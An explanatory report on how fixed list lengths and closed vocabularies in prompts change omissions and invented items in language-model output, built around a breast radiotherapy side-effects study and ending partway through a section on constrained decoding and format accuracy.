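# Fixed list lengths and closed vocabularies in prompts: their effect on omissions and invented items in language-model output

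## What the constraints are and how errors in a list are counted

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. People often ask for a list, such as the side effects of a treatment, the tasks agreed at a meeting or the subjects of a customer's complaint. The model can leave out items that belong in the list or include items that don't. How often it makes each error depends partly on the elicitation, which is the combination of the instruction, the answer format and any options offered. Prompts commonly state how many items the list should have or supply the terms it may contain.

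Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, tried both choices on one medical request. They gave seven models the records of breast cancer patients and asked about each patient's radiation treatment in four ways:

- Free-form generation, with no set number and no supplied terms: "list the short- and long-term side effects of the patient's radiation treatment."
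- The same request, but for 20–30 side effects.
- A list of 31 possible side effects, from brachial plexopathy (damage to the nerves of the shoulder and arm) to temporary hair loss, with the instruction to identify the relevant ones.
- That list again, with the instruction to identify 20–30 relevant ones.

### Counts, vocabularies and forms

The number in such a prompt is a count constraint. It can be exact ("list 10 side effects"), a minimum ("at least 10"), a maximum ("up to 10") or a range ("20–30"). The supplied list is a closed vocabulary, and the model has to choose every answer from it. A form that accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed" as a customer's mood has a closed vocabulary of three terms.

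An answer needs a fixed layout when another program has to read it. A schema describes that layout in machine-readable form, including its fields, their types and the lengths of its lists. Most schemas are written in JSON Schema, where "minItems": 3 requires a list to have at least three entries and "enum" introduces a closed vocabulary. Minimums above one are uncommon. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, report that 7.7% of 9,542 real-world schemas set a minimum of at least one entry on a list of text strings or records, and 0.3% set a minimum of two or more.

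A required field is one that the schema forces the model to fill. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models a form with a required field for a customer's mood, together with a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. An escape option is a value the model may use when the input lacks the information needed to fill a field, such as "insufficient_evidence" or null, which means "no value" in JSON.

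A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the prompt and what it has written so far. A shown constraint is part of the prompt, so it makes some tokens more likely, but the model can still break it. With an enforced constraint, the software blocks every token that would violate the schema, a technique called constrained decoding. Usman points out that the model then cannot even refuse in ordinary prose, because no permitted sequence of tokens spells out a refusal.

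### Omissions and four kinds of wrong item

Suppose clinicians have written a reference list of five side effects of a patient's radiation treatment: fatigue, radiation dermatitis (inflamed skin), breast swelling, lymphedema (swelling from poor lymph drainage) and rib fracture. These are the true items. A model returns six entries: fatigue, radiation dermatitis, breast swelling, cystitis, tamoxifen and "radiogenic sternal drift".

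Lymphedema and rib fracture are omissions, and a reader of the six entries can't notice them without already knowing the answer. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, make this point about clinical software that summarises patients' records. A doctor can catch an unsupported claim by following its link to the source note, but has to read the whole record to find a missing fact, which is the work the software was meant to save. All eight clinicians interviewed for an ongoing study raised made-up content as a worry, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

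"Radiogenic sternal drift" is an invented item, since no such condition exists. Cystitis is an inflammation of the bladder that radiation to the pelvis can cause. On a list for breast radiation, it is a misapplied item, meaning a real term that does not apply to the case. Seah and colleagues saw several models make this mistake.

If a patient's record mentions the drug tamoxifen and the model copies it into a list of side effects, the entry is grounded padding, meaning real text from the source that is not the kind of item the prompt asked for. Barali and Paudel give the example of an email containing a single request. The schema shown to the model required at least three, and the model returned the request, a sentence of background and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". A program that checks only whether each entry occurs in the email would accept all three. Such errors can far outnumber inventions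 even without a minimum count. Qian (2026), cited by Barali and Paudel, audited names extracted from reports on cyberattacks and attributed 65.6% of the wrong entries to background mentions and 1.2% to text with no support in the report. Grounded padding is not always easy to distinguish from invention, though. When Barali and Paudel compared their sorting program with labels they had assigned by hand, it was right in 85% of the cases it classified as the wrong kind of item and in only 69% of those it classified as invented.

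An out-of-vocabulary item is an entry in the output that is not on the list of permitted terms. In *Zero-MELO* (2026), two models had to name the small gesture in a video clip using exact strings from a set in the prompt. Depending on the model and the collection of clips, between 0.79% and 7.89% of clips received at least one label from outside the set, such as "Touching or scratching jaw". Such items tend to be sensible. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), the largest model sorted customer messages under topics it had learned in training. In 0.26% of cases it gave a topic outside that set, typically something like "shipping-issue", which looks just like a valid topic.

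An entry is out of vocabulary if it is missing from the supplied list, so it can also fall under one of the other labels. Cystitis is both misapplied and absent from the 31 terms that Seah and colleagues supplied. "Inflamed skin" would also be out of vocabulary, although it is a good name for radiation dermatitis. An out-of-vocabulary entry may also exist outside the list. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) discusses logs containing 860 calls by the model gpt-oss-120b to apply_patch, a software tool that nobody had defined for the task. The model calls this tool whenever it edits a file, whether or not the tool is defined. The paper distinguishes these calls from tools that the model described when asked but never used, and applies the word "confabulated" only to the latter.

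### Why rates of "hallucination" do not compare

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for any of these wrong items, but they seldom mean the same ones. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and most reported a single error rate without separating types of error. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word for wrong answers that a model gives without any sign of doubt. By that definition, a model that writes "insufficient evidence" when the evidence was available has omitted a true item but has not hallucinated.

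Studies differ in what they count as an invented item. Seah and colleagues count cystitis on a breast radiation list as a hallucination. *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), a study of manufacturing software, uses the word for made-up identifiers, such as "BOND-1" where the valid one is "S4". *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), a study of add-ons for AI agents, uses it for recommended names that belong to no real add-on. Usman prefers "fabrication" and counts any concrete value in a field that the input has no information about.

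Whether a constraint appears to work can depend on how errors are defined. An enforced vocabulary rules out "BOND-1" completely, so the problem disappears by the measure in *Template-as-Ontology*. But a model can still output "S6" when the question was about "S4", and a study that counted misapplied items would include that error.

Reducing one kind of error can also increase another. *CLOSE* (2026) presents a method for removing objects from image descriptions when they are not in the picture. The standard score for this task counts only objects in an official vocabulary. On 500 images, a check limited to that vocabulary removed every wrong object the score counts, but the model reworded some of them, and wrong objects outside the vocabulary rose from 153 to 210. A check with a much larger vocabulary cut the total number of wrong objects from 312 to 9. It also removed 24% of the objects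 that were in the pictures, and a hallucination rate does not measure such omissions.

Studies also differ in the unit they count. *Skills That Don't Exist* measures the share of unique names that are false. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* measures the share of cases in which the answer contains at least one hallucinated item. This difference matters when a study tests the effect of list length. If every entry independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of ten-item lists and 64% of twenty-item lists contain an error. The per-case measure therefore makes asking for more items look harmful, even though each entry is just as reliable.

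*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) concludes that differing concepts of hallucination make it hard to compare findings or estimate how common the problem is. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical summaries in which reported rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and evaluation method. A comparison between ways of prompting is therefore much more reliable within a single study that uses one definition and one unit of counting than across several studies.

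### Precision, recall and F1

Write n for the number of true items in the reference list, k for the number of distinct items the model returns, and t for the number of returned items that are true. Then:

- precision = t / k, the share of returned items that are true items
- recall = t / n, the share of true items that the model returned
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2t / (k + n)

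F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge derive the shorter form on the right, which makes limits easier to work out.

The six-item list above has three true entries, and the reference list has five. Precision is 3/6, or 0.50; recall is 3/5, or 0.60; and F1 is 6/11, or about 0.55. Cystitis, tamoxifen and the invented condition all lower precision by the same amount, so a study of which kinds of error a constraint causes has to classify the wrong entries separately.

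Either measure is easy to raise by letting the other fall. A model that names only fatigue has perfect precision and a recall of 0.20. A search engine can always reach a recall of 1 by returning every document it holds, according to a textbook from Stanford NLP. A model given a closed vocabulary can likewise return the whole list. The resulting score is called the select-all baseline, and a model should beat it before anyone credits the model with choosing well. When 12 of the 31 terms in a list apply, the baseline has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.39 and an F1 of 0.56.

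All three measures depend on a decision about when an entry matches a true item, and that decision can favour one format. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) compares free-text recommendations of laptops with choices from a numbered list. The list scored 16.9 percentage points higher, but most of that gap came from free-text answers in which the matching program found no product name. The program found a name in only 75% of the free-text answers and could miss an explicit "Dell XPS 13", whereas every numbered choice counted as valid. On the requests where it found a name in every free-text answer, the gap was 1.4 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include a sizeable difference in either direction.

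The reference list can also be wrong. Barali and Paudel cite a study of GPT-4 by Han and colleagues (2024), in which between 11.7% and 48.5% of the errors in four extraction tasks were pieces of text that the test set had not marked. Some of those may well have been correct.

Average F1 can differ from the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. Suppose that one patient's list has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another's has the reverse. Average precision and average recall are both 0.6, which would give an F1 of 0.6, but each list has an F1 of only 0.33, so the average F1 is also 0.33. Seah and colleagues average F1 over patients, which is why their F1 figures cannot be calculated from the precision and recall printed beside them.

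### The limits that a count sets

A stated count limits these scores regardless of which items the model lists. The number of true entries, t, cannot exceed k, the number of entries in the list, or n, the number of true items that exist. Precision is therefore at most n/k when k is greater than n, and recall is at most k/n when k is less than n. Replacing t with the smaller of n and k gives the highest possible F1.

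Suppose a treatment has 12 true side effects. If a prompt requires 20 and the model lists 20 distinct entries, at least 8 are wrong, so precision cannot exceed 12/20, or 0.60, whichever model is used. If the prompt limits the list to 5, at least 7 side effects are omitted, so recall cannot exceed 5/12, or about 0.42.

| Items returned (n = 12) | Highest precision | Highest recall | Highest F1 | Fewest wrong items | Fewest omissions |
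|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |

These limits are best cases. A model asked for 20 side effects may return 20 entries and still miss some of the 12. The limits also assume that the model returns k distinct items. If the count is only a shown constraint, the model can stop at 12, and if the form has an escape option, it can write "N/A" in the other eight places. Barali and Paudel therefore leave placeholders and repeated entries out of their counts.

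Search engine evaluation involves the same arithmetic. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives the example of a query with 8 relevant documents, for which even a perfect system reaches a precision of only 0.4 in its top 20. Because this ceiling depends on the number of relevant documents, precision at a fixed length averages badly over different queries. The same problem affects a fixed count applied to patients with different numbers of side effects. One remedy is R-precision, which cuts each list off at exactly n, so that precision and recall both equal t/n and a perfect system scores 1. An evaluator with a reference list can do this, but someone writing a prompt usually doesn't know n, because it is part of what they are asking.

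*BEIR* (2021), a collection of tests for search systems, corrects recall differently. When a query has 500 relevant documents, the top 100 results can reach a recall of at most 0.2, so *BEIR* divides t by the smaller of k and n instead of by n. A model with room for only five side effects would then score 1 for listing five correct ones out of 12. That is fair to the model, but the patient would still not hear about the other seven.

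## A test of both constraints: side effects of breast radiotherapy

A doctor who asks a patient to consent to radiotherapy has to explain its side effects, including some that may appear years later. At the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning in June 2026, Seah and colleagues presented a test of whether language models can list these side effects. They used the same patients and scoring for four prompts, which differed in whether they specified a count and supplied a list, so the results are directly comparable.

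### Patients, models and answer key

The researchers built 21 profiles of breast cancer patients from public synthetic and benchmark data and formatted them like hospital records. Each profile had two versions, one that described the treatment only as "radiation" and one that also included the type of radiation or the part of the body treated.

The answer key came from consent documents at two academic medical centres. A team that included more than seven breast radiation oncologists turned these documents into a reference that lists each treatment's side effects by dose schedule and area treated. It also records how common each effect is and whether it appears early or late. Most profiles have about 20–30 true side effects, and the researchers chose the range in their prompts to match this.

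Five of the seven models have weights that anyone can download: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3-Medium. The other two are OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.3. Each model answered each prompt once, with a bulleted list of at most 1,000 tokens. The five open models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always gives the same list.

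To allow for differences in wording, Seah and colleagues used a separate copy of o4-mini to match entries to the key by meaning. Its results agreed with human judgement 96% of the time, but the check covered only 30 examples, and o4-mini had also generated the lists.

### Results of the four prompts

In free-form generation, precision ranged from 0.15 for Llama to 0.81 for Gemma, and recall ranged from 0.25 for Gemma to 0.60 for GPT-5.3. Gemma's entries were the most likely to be right, but its lists left out three quarters of the true side effects.

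Asking for 20–30 effects lowered every model's precision by between 0.09 and 0.52. Recall rose by at most 0.07 in three models and fell by up to 0.15 in the other four. F1 fell for all seven.

Supplying the 31 terms, by contrast, raised both precision and recall for every model. Llama's precision rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and o4-mini's recall from 0.57 to 0.87. When the prompt also asked for 20–30 of the terms, recall rose further for six of the models, with the largest gain for Mistral, from 0.49 to 0.91. GPT-5.3's recall fell from 0.87 to 0.86. Adding the count lowered precision by between 0.01 and 0.11 for six models, but Qwen's precision fell from 0.63 to 0.22.

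Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1, in that order. The scores in the second row are those in the first plus the changes that Seah and colleagues report.

| Prompt | GPT-5.3 | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 0.79 / 0.60 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.25 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.37 / 0.34 |
| Free-form, 20–30 items | 0.58 / 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.27 / 0.12 |
| Selection from 31 terms | 0.90 / 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.70 / 0.54 |
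| Selection, 20–30 items | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.22 / 0.86 / 0.31 |

Some of these averages are uncertain because they come from only 21 profiles. The 95% interval for Qwen's precision in plain selection runs from 0.48 to 0.78, while GPT-5.3's runs from 0.87 to 0.93. This uncertainty is too small to explain the main changes. For example, the interval for Gemma's loss of precision under the free-form count is 0.47 to 0.57.

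### What the longer lists contained

The lists' rough length can also be calculated from the scores. Recall divided by precision gives k/n, the length of the list relative to the number of true items. The next table applies this ratio to a patient with 25 true side effects. Its figures are rough estimates made for this report from average scores, not counts from the paper.

| Estimated entries (n = 25) | Free-form | Free-form, 20–30 | Selection | Selection, 20–30 |
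|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 19 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| o4-mini | 18 | 27 | 24 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 24 | 10 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 25 | 14 | 27 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 14 | 59 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25 | 68 | 28 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 133 | 16 | 26 |

By these estimates, GPT-5.3's free-form list has 19 entries, of which 15 are true. When the prompt asks for 20–30 entries, the list grows to 25, of which 14 or 15 are true. The number of wrong entries rises from about 4 to between 10 and 11, and the patient learns of no additional side effects. Gemma's list triples from 8 entries to 24 but gains less than one true entry.

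A list of 25 side effects could have perfect precision for a patient with 25 true ones, so the arithmetic ceiling on precision does not explain the loss, though it does matter when a form demands three requests from an email that contains one. The models failed to produce more of the true effects and filled the list with other things. The scores don't show how many of the additional entries were inventions and how many were misapplied items such as cystitis.

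The results for Llama, Phi and Qwen are harder to interpret. Their lists under the free-form count have an estimated 59 entries or more, although the prompt asked for at most 30, so something besides the requested number must have lengthened them. But the finding doesn't depend on these three models, because the other four kept close to the requested length and their precision still fell by 0.20 to 0.52.

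When the models selected terms from a list, giving them a count mostly corrected a tendency to stop early. Without a count, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi chose an estimated 10 to 16 terms, well short of 25. With one, Llama and Mistral chose 26 or 27, which explains most of their gain in recall. Gemma chose only about 17, below the minimum of 20, which was possible because the prompt stated the count but nothing enforced it.

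### Rare effects, late effects and small changes to the record

Average recall doesn't show which side effects the lists leave out, so Seah and colleagues calculated recall separately for common, uncommon, rare and extremely rare effects, averaging over the four prompts. Gemma's lists included 60% of the common effects but only 21% of the rare ones and 20% of the extremely rare ones. For GPT-5.3, the corresponding figures were 82%, 57% and 72%. Many models left out pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, even though it was on the supplied list.

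The five open models were weak on late effects. Gemma's recall was 0.44 for early effects and 0.29 for late ones, and Mistral's was 0.59 and 0.49. OpenAI's two models did better on late effects than on early ones, and GPT-5.3's recall was 0.69 for early effects and 0.79 for late ones. Omitting late effects matters because some, such as lymphedema, heart disease and a second cancer, can be serious. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiotherapy consent form for breast cancer* (2023) warns patients that late effects may start years after treatment and may be permanent.

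These averages combine all four prompts, so they can't show whether a count or a supplied list is especially useful for rare or late effects. That would be worth knowing because a clinician is more likely to need reminding of pericarditis than of fatigue.

The two versions of each profile tested how much a list changes when the record describes the radiation more precisely. The overlap ratio is the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in either. In free-form generation, it ranged from 0.21 for Llama to 0.68 for Gemma. GPT-5.3's ratio of 0.53 is about what two lists of 20 would have if they shared 14 entries. Asking for 20–30 effects made little difference for most models. GPT-5.3's ratio fell to 0.49, and Qwen's rose from 0.26 to 0.36.

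Seah and colleagues see a risk here, since the list a patient receives could depend on how fully someone filled in the record. But some of the change is appropriate, because the reference assigns different effects to different treated areas. The ratio cannot separate appropriate changes from inappropriate ones. OpenAI's models may also give different answers to an identical prompt, and the experiment took only one answer each time. The researchers left selection out of this test because choosing from a fixed list would artificially raise the overlap.

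### Returning the whole list

The high scores for selection are less impressive because the list contained few wrong answers. For most patients, about 20–30 of the 31 terms are true, so the select-all baseline also scores high. The table gives the baseline's scores, which are new calculations, not results from the paper. They assume that every true side effect is on the supplied list.

| True items among the 31 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong entries |
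|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 11 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 6 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1 |

When the models selected effects without being given a count, five of the seven had an F1 of 0.65 or less. This is below the baseline of returning every effect on the list, even for a patient with only 20 true effects. O4-mini scored 0.89 and GPT-5.3 scored 0.88, about the same as the baseline for a patient with 25 true effects.

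Adding the count raised Llama to 0.81 and Mistral to 0.88, while Gemma, Phi and Qwen remained below 0.78. The best F1 in the experiment was o4-mini's 0.91, in selection with a count. Even that score beats the select-all baseline only if patients typically have 25 or fewer true effects.

Precision needs a similar comparison. If terms were picked at random from the list, the share that were correct would, on average, equal the share of the list that is true for the patient. That is 65% for a patient with 20 true effects and 81% for a patient with 25, however many terms are picked. So most of Llama's jump from 0.15 to 0.87 would be expected from any program that kept to the list.

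Every model except Qwen had a precision between 0.83 and 0.92 in plain selection. This is much better than chance if patients typically have 20 true effects, and slightly better if they have 25. If they have 28, choosing at random would score 0.90, and only o4-mini did better than that. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that models can judge which listed effects apply to a particular patient.

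The test gives much better evidence that supplying a good list improves the answer. When GPT-5.3 selects from the list, it leaves out about 3 of 25 true effects, compared with 10 in free-form generation, and it includes fewer wrong entries. Much of this improvement is due to the clinicians who wrote the list.

Whether the model's selection is better than the full list depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For a patient with 25 true effects, GPT-5.3 would omit about three and include two or three that do not apply. The full list would omit none and include six that do not apply. F1 weights omissions and wrong entries equally, but a clinician might reasonably consider omissions worse and prefer the full list.

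Paper consent forms already use fixed lists. Hartford Hospital's *Consent for Radiation Therapy to the Breast Only* lists the same reactions for everyone who has that treatment, with a note that inflammation of the heart's lining applies only to treatment of the left breast.

### Qwen's precision of 0.22

Choosing too many terms from this list cannot produce the precision of 0.22 that Qwen had in selection with a count. Seah and colleagues describe the result as over-selection, meaning that the model chose too many terms to reach the requested number, but choosing every term on the list would give a precision of at least 0.65 for any patient with 20 or more true effects.

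Even deliberately bad choices would score higher. For a patient with 20 true effects, the list contains 11 wrong terms. The worst selection of 20 distinct terms includes all 11 and must also include 9 true ones, for a precision of 9/20, or 0.45. For a patient with 25 true effects, the worst selection has a precision of 14/20, or 0.70.

Qwen's recall of 0.86 means that it found about 21 or 22 of the 25 true effects. If those were only 22% of its entries, the list had about 98 entries, more than three times the number of terms in the supplied vocabulary. Unless the scores are wrong, most of the entries were repeats or terms from outside the vocabulary.

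The model could have produced terms outside the vocabulary, because the software did not restrict its output to the list. But to account for the score on their own, such terms would have to number more than 60, even though the model had been instructed to choose among 31 terms.

Repetition is a more likely explanation. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes how language models sometimes get stuck and write the same lines until they reach the length limit. Each repetition tends to make the next one more probable. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model cannot leave the loop while the repeated token remains the most probable. The open models in the side-effects experiment all used greedy decoding, and their limit of 1,000 tokens leaves room for roughly a hundred short bullet points.

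Lists seem especially prone to this problem. Chen and Wang tested each model with its recommended settings. They found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's answers to prompts for structured output, such as lists, tables and JSON, and in none of its answers to prose prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16% and 7%. On the structured prompts, 23% of Llama's items were duplicates.

They also examined Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the unexplained score, by giving it passages that already repeated many times. Under a common sampling method that discards improbable tokens, the model could not leave 99% of the loops in the last repetitions they measured. This test did not measure how often the model starts a loop.

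Some evidence points the other way. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to several models under greedy decoding. Models trained to reason at length often looped, while ordinary Qwen2.5 models barely did. However, the test included a smaller Qwen2.5 model than the one that listed side effects, and solving a mathematics problem is quite unlike writing a bulleted list.

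Seah and colleagues define precision over the set of side effects that a model returns, and a set counts a repeated entry only once. Identical repeats could therefore have lowered Qwen's precision only if their scoring program departed from this definition, for example by dividing the number of matched terms by the number of lines. Checking Qwen's raw lists would show whether repeats lowered its precision.

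The same doubt applies to Llama's free-form precision of 0.15, the lowest in that condition. The researchers take it as a sign of substantial hallucination, but Llama's estimated list has 78 entries for a patient with 25 true effects. If most of the 78 entries are repeats, the model was repeating itself, and the practical remedy is to remove duplicates or change the decoding settings. If they are different side effects, the model was adding many wrong ones, and a supplied list would be a sensible response.

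### A list and an answer key from the same source

The 31 terms and the answer key come from the same clinicians' reference, which favours selection over free-form generation. Selecting from the list can only produce effects that the clinicians included for some breast treatment, whereas free-form generation may produce a real effect that their documents omit and the scoring therefore counts as wrong.

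The consent form from the Royal College of Radiologists includes shoulder stiffness and the possibility that the treated breast will not produce milk, but neither effect is among the 31 terms. Cancer Research UK's *Radiotherapy for breast cancer* also describes stiffness and pain in the arm and shoulder. A model that listed shoulder stiffness would give a patient useful information, but its precision would fall.

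The British form also comes from a formal process. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *National standard site-specific radiotherapy consent forms*, a national steering group reviews and approves the template and the method for collecting side effects. Its members include oncologists, a radiographer, a nurse, a lawyer and a patient representative. There is no obvious reason to count side effects as errors when they are on the British list but not in the American key.

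Gaps in the key probably lowered all the free-form scores. They may have lowered them more when the prompt asked for 20–30 effects, because a longer list is more likely to include a real effect that the key lacks. But these gaps are unlikely to explain the whole drop. GPT-5.3 gave an estimated six or seven more wrong entries when the prompt specified a count than when it didn't, and the British form lists only a few effects that the 31 terms do not cover. Cystitis is on neither the British form nor Hartford Hospital's.

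The range of 20–30 also came from the key, which affects the two count prompts differently. In free-form generation, it strengthens the case against a count, since precision fell even though the number was about right. In selection, it gave the models a valuable hint that most of the 31 listed terms applied, and a model that followed the instruction could leave out at most 11. Llama's precision under that prompt was 0.81, the same as random picking would score for a patient with 25 true effects.

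The range is plausible for breast radiotherapy. Hartford Hospital lists 23 reactions, though several are milder and more severe forms of the same effect, and the British form has 24 entries. But someone writing a prompt for another treatment would first have to find the right number. A clinician who already had a reference list to count from could give the patient that list instead.

A longer vocabulary would better test a model's judgement. Suppose the list also contained 31 side effects that occur only when doctors irradiate other parts of the body, such as cystitis. For a patient with 25 true effects, the select-all baseline's precision would fall from 0.81 to 0.40, and its F1 from 0.89 to 0.57. A model that could tell which effects breast radiotherapy causes would score as well as before.

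## Constraints requested in the prompt and constraints enforced during generation

In the radiotherapy experiment, Gemma could choose fewer terms than the prompt specified. Software that controls generation can prevent this, but the model must then fill the places it would have left empty.

### How constrained decoding works

The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output. It then repeats four steps for each token:

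1. The model scores every token it could write next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
2. The software compares the text so far with the grammar and sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It draws one token at random according to the new probabilities, or takes the most probable one under greedy decoding, and adds it to the text.

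*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact rule for the second step. A token is allowed only if the text can still be completed into a valid output once that token is added. The token that ends the answer is allowed only when the output is already valid, so the model cannot stop partway through a required structure.

Suppose a schema requires a list of at least three side effects, and the model has written an opening bracket and "fatigue". It gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.95 and a comma, which would introduce another entry, 0.05. The list is too short to end here, so the software enforcing the schema blocks the bracket, and the comma's probability rises to 1. The same happens after the second entry. After the third, the software allows both, and the model can end the list. To enforce a maximum length, the software blocks the comma once the list is full.

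For a closed vocabulary, the software blocks any token that would not continue a permitted term. If "lymphedema" is the only term that begins with "lymph", the model must complete that word once it has generated "lymph". The check is more complicated in practice because a model's tokens do not match a grammar's symbols. For example, one token may contain both a closing quotation mark and a closing bracket. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how software has to work out which combinations of symbols each token could represent.

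### When the software blocks the preferred answer

Consider a form that records a customer's mood. For one support ticket, the model favours "unclear", but the schema allows only the other three answers. If each answer is a single token, the probabilities change as follows:

| Answer | Model's probability | After blocking "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | 0.70 | 0 |
| mixed | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| negative | 0.10 | 0.33 |
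| positive | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The three permitted answers had a total probability of 0.30, so the software divides each answer's probability by 0.30. "Mixed" is still three times as probable as "positive". But without the constraint, the model would have given a verdict on only 30% of such tickets, and now it gives one every time. Under greedy decoding, the verdict is always "mixed". Someone reading the completed form can't distinguish this "mixed" from one to which the model gave a probability of 0.99.

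Whether this does harm depends on which answer is correct. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens never lowers the probability of the correct answer if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. If the customer was unhappy, "negative" is correct, and its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.33. If the ticket contains no evidence of the customer's mood, "unclear" is correct, and its probability falls from 0.70 to zero. The proof does not cover this second case, which can arise whenever a required field has no option such as "unclear".

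Answers of several tokens introduce another distortion. Suppose the permitted terms are "breast swelling" and "rib fracture". The model starts with "breast" 60% of the time and "rib" 40%. After "breast", it would write "pain" 90% of the time and "swelling" 10%. After "rib", it always writes "fracture". Without enforcement, it would produce "breast swelling" 6% of the time and "rib fracture" 40%, making "rib fracture" almost seven times as likely.

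With enforcement, both first words are allowed, because each can begin a permitted term. Once the model has written "breast", the software blocks "pain", leaving only "swelling". The form therefore contains "breast swelling" 60% of the time, although the model gives it a much lower probability than "rib fracture". *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) attributes this distortion to checking only whether a valid ending exists, not how probable that ending is under the model. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that blocking tokens one step at a time is not, in general, equivalent to choosing among the model's complete valid answers. Choosing among complete answers would give "rib fracture" 87% of the time, but doing so exactly usually takes too much computation.

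### What enforcement guarantees

Enforcing constraints during generation can guarantee an output's form, including the length of its lists and the use of permitted terms. A schema that allowed only the 31 breast radiotherapy terms and required at least 20 entries would rule out both Gemma's list of 17 and the misapplied item "cystitis".

Enforcing the schema during generation would not make the list true, relevant or complete. The model could still include inflammation of the heart's lining for a patient whose treatment came nowhere near the heart, or leave out lymphedema. It could also write "fatigue" twenty times unless the schema forbade repeats.

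*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that even the guarantee of correct format applies only to finished outputs. If the model reaches its token limit before writing the closing bracket, the list will be incomplete and another program may be unable to read it.

### Does a fixed format make answers less accurate?

Researchers have given more attention to whether a model reasons less well when it has to write in a fixed format. They mostly measure accuracy on questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics problems. These tests do not count omissions or invented items, and declining to answer is never correct. They are still relevant to lists, because a format that disrupts a model's reasoning could also affect its choice of items.

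The dispute began with Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024). *Let Me Speak Freely?* compared answers in ordinary text with answers in a JSON format requested in the prompt and answers in JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return valid JSON without enforcing a particular schema. When asked to join the last letters of four names, Llama-3-8B got 70% right in ordinary text, 28% with JSON requested in the prompt and 8% in JSON mode.

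Some of these losses came mainly from causes other than blocked tokens. On the same task in JSON mode, GPT-3.5 put its answer before its reasoning in every reply, so it answered without working anything out first. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt found that a prompt used for Llama's JSON-mode test told the model to "use the tool" but did not mention JSON or name the fields. With a new prompt that Kurt wrote to show the format and a worked example, Llama scored 73% when the prompt requested JSON and 77% when software enforced it.

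Kurt works for .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, so he has an interest in the result. But Tam and colleagues also found that enforcing a complete schema did little harm to accuracy. With the schema enforced, GPT-4o-mini scored 86% on the letters task, compared with 83% in ordinary text and 76% in JSON mode. On two other reasoning tasks, it scored one to three points lower with the enforced schema than in ordinary text.

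JSON mode improved accuracy when the task was to choose one of 49 diagnoses. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 42% in ordinary text to 85% in JSON mode, and GPT-3.5 rose from 44% to 52%. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format reduced errors by narrowing the possible answers.

Studies from 2026 separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, but they make different comparisons:

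- Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested free-form answers, answers in a requested format, and answers in the same format with enforcement.
- Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, compared requested JSON with an enforced schema in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a user's own device.
- Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, compared free-form reasoning with requested JSON and did not test constrained decoding.
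- Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same and switched enforcement on or off.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. A dash means that the study reports no comparable figure.

| Study and test | Free-form | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: six open models, three kinds of problem | 61.5 | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Ray: three models under 2 billion parameters, five tasks | – | 19.7 | 11.0 |
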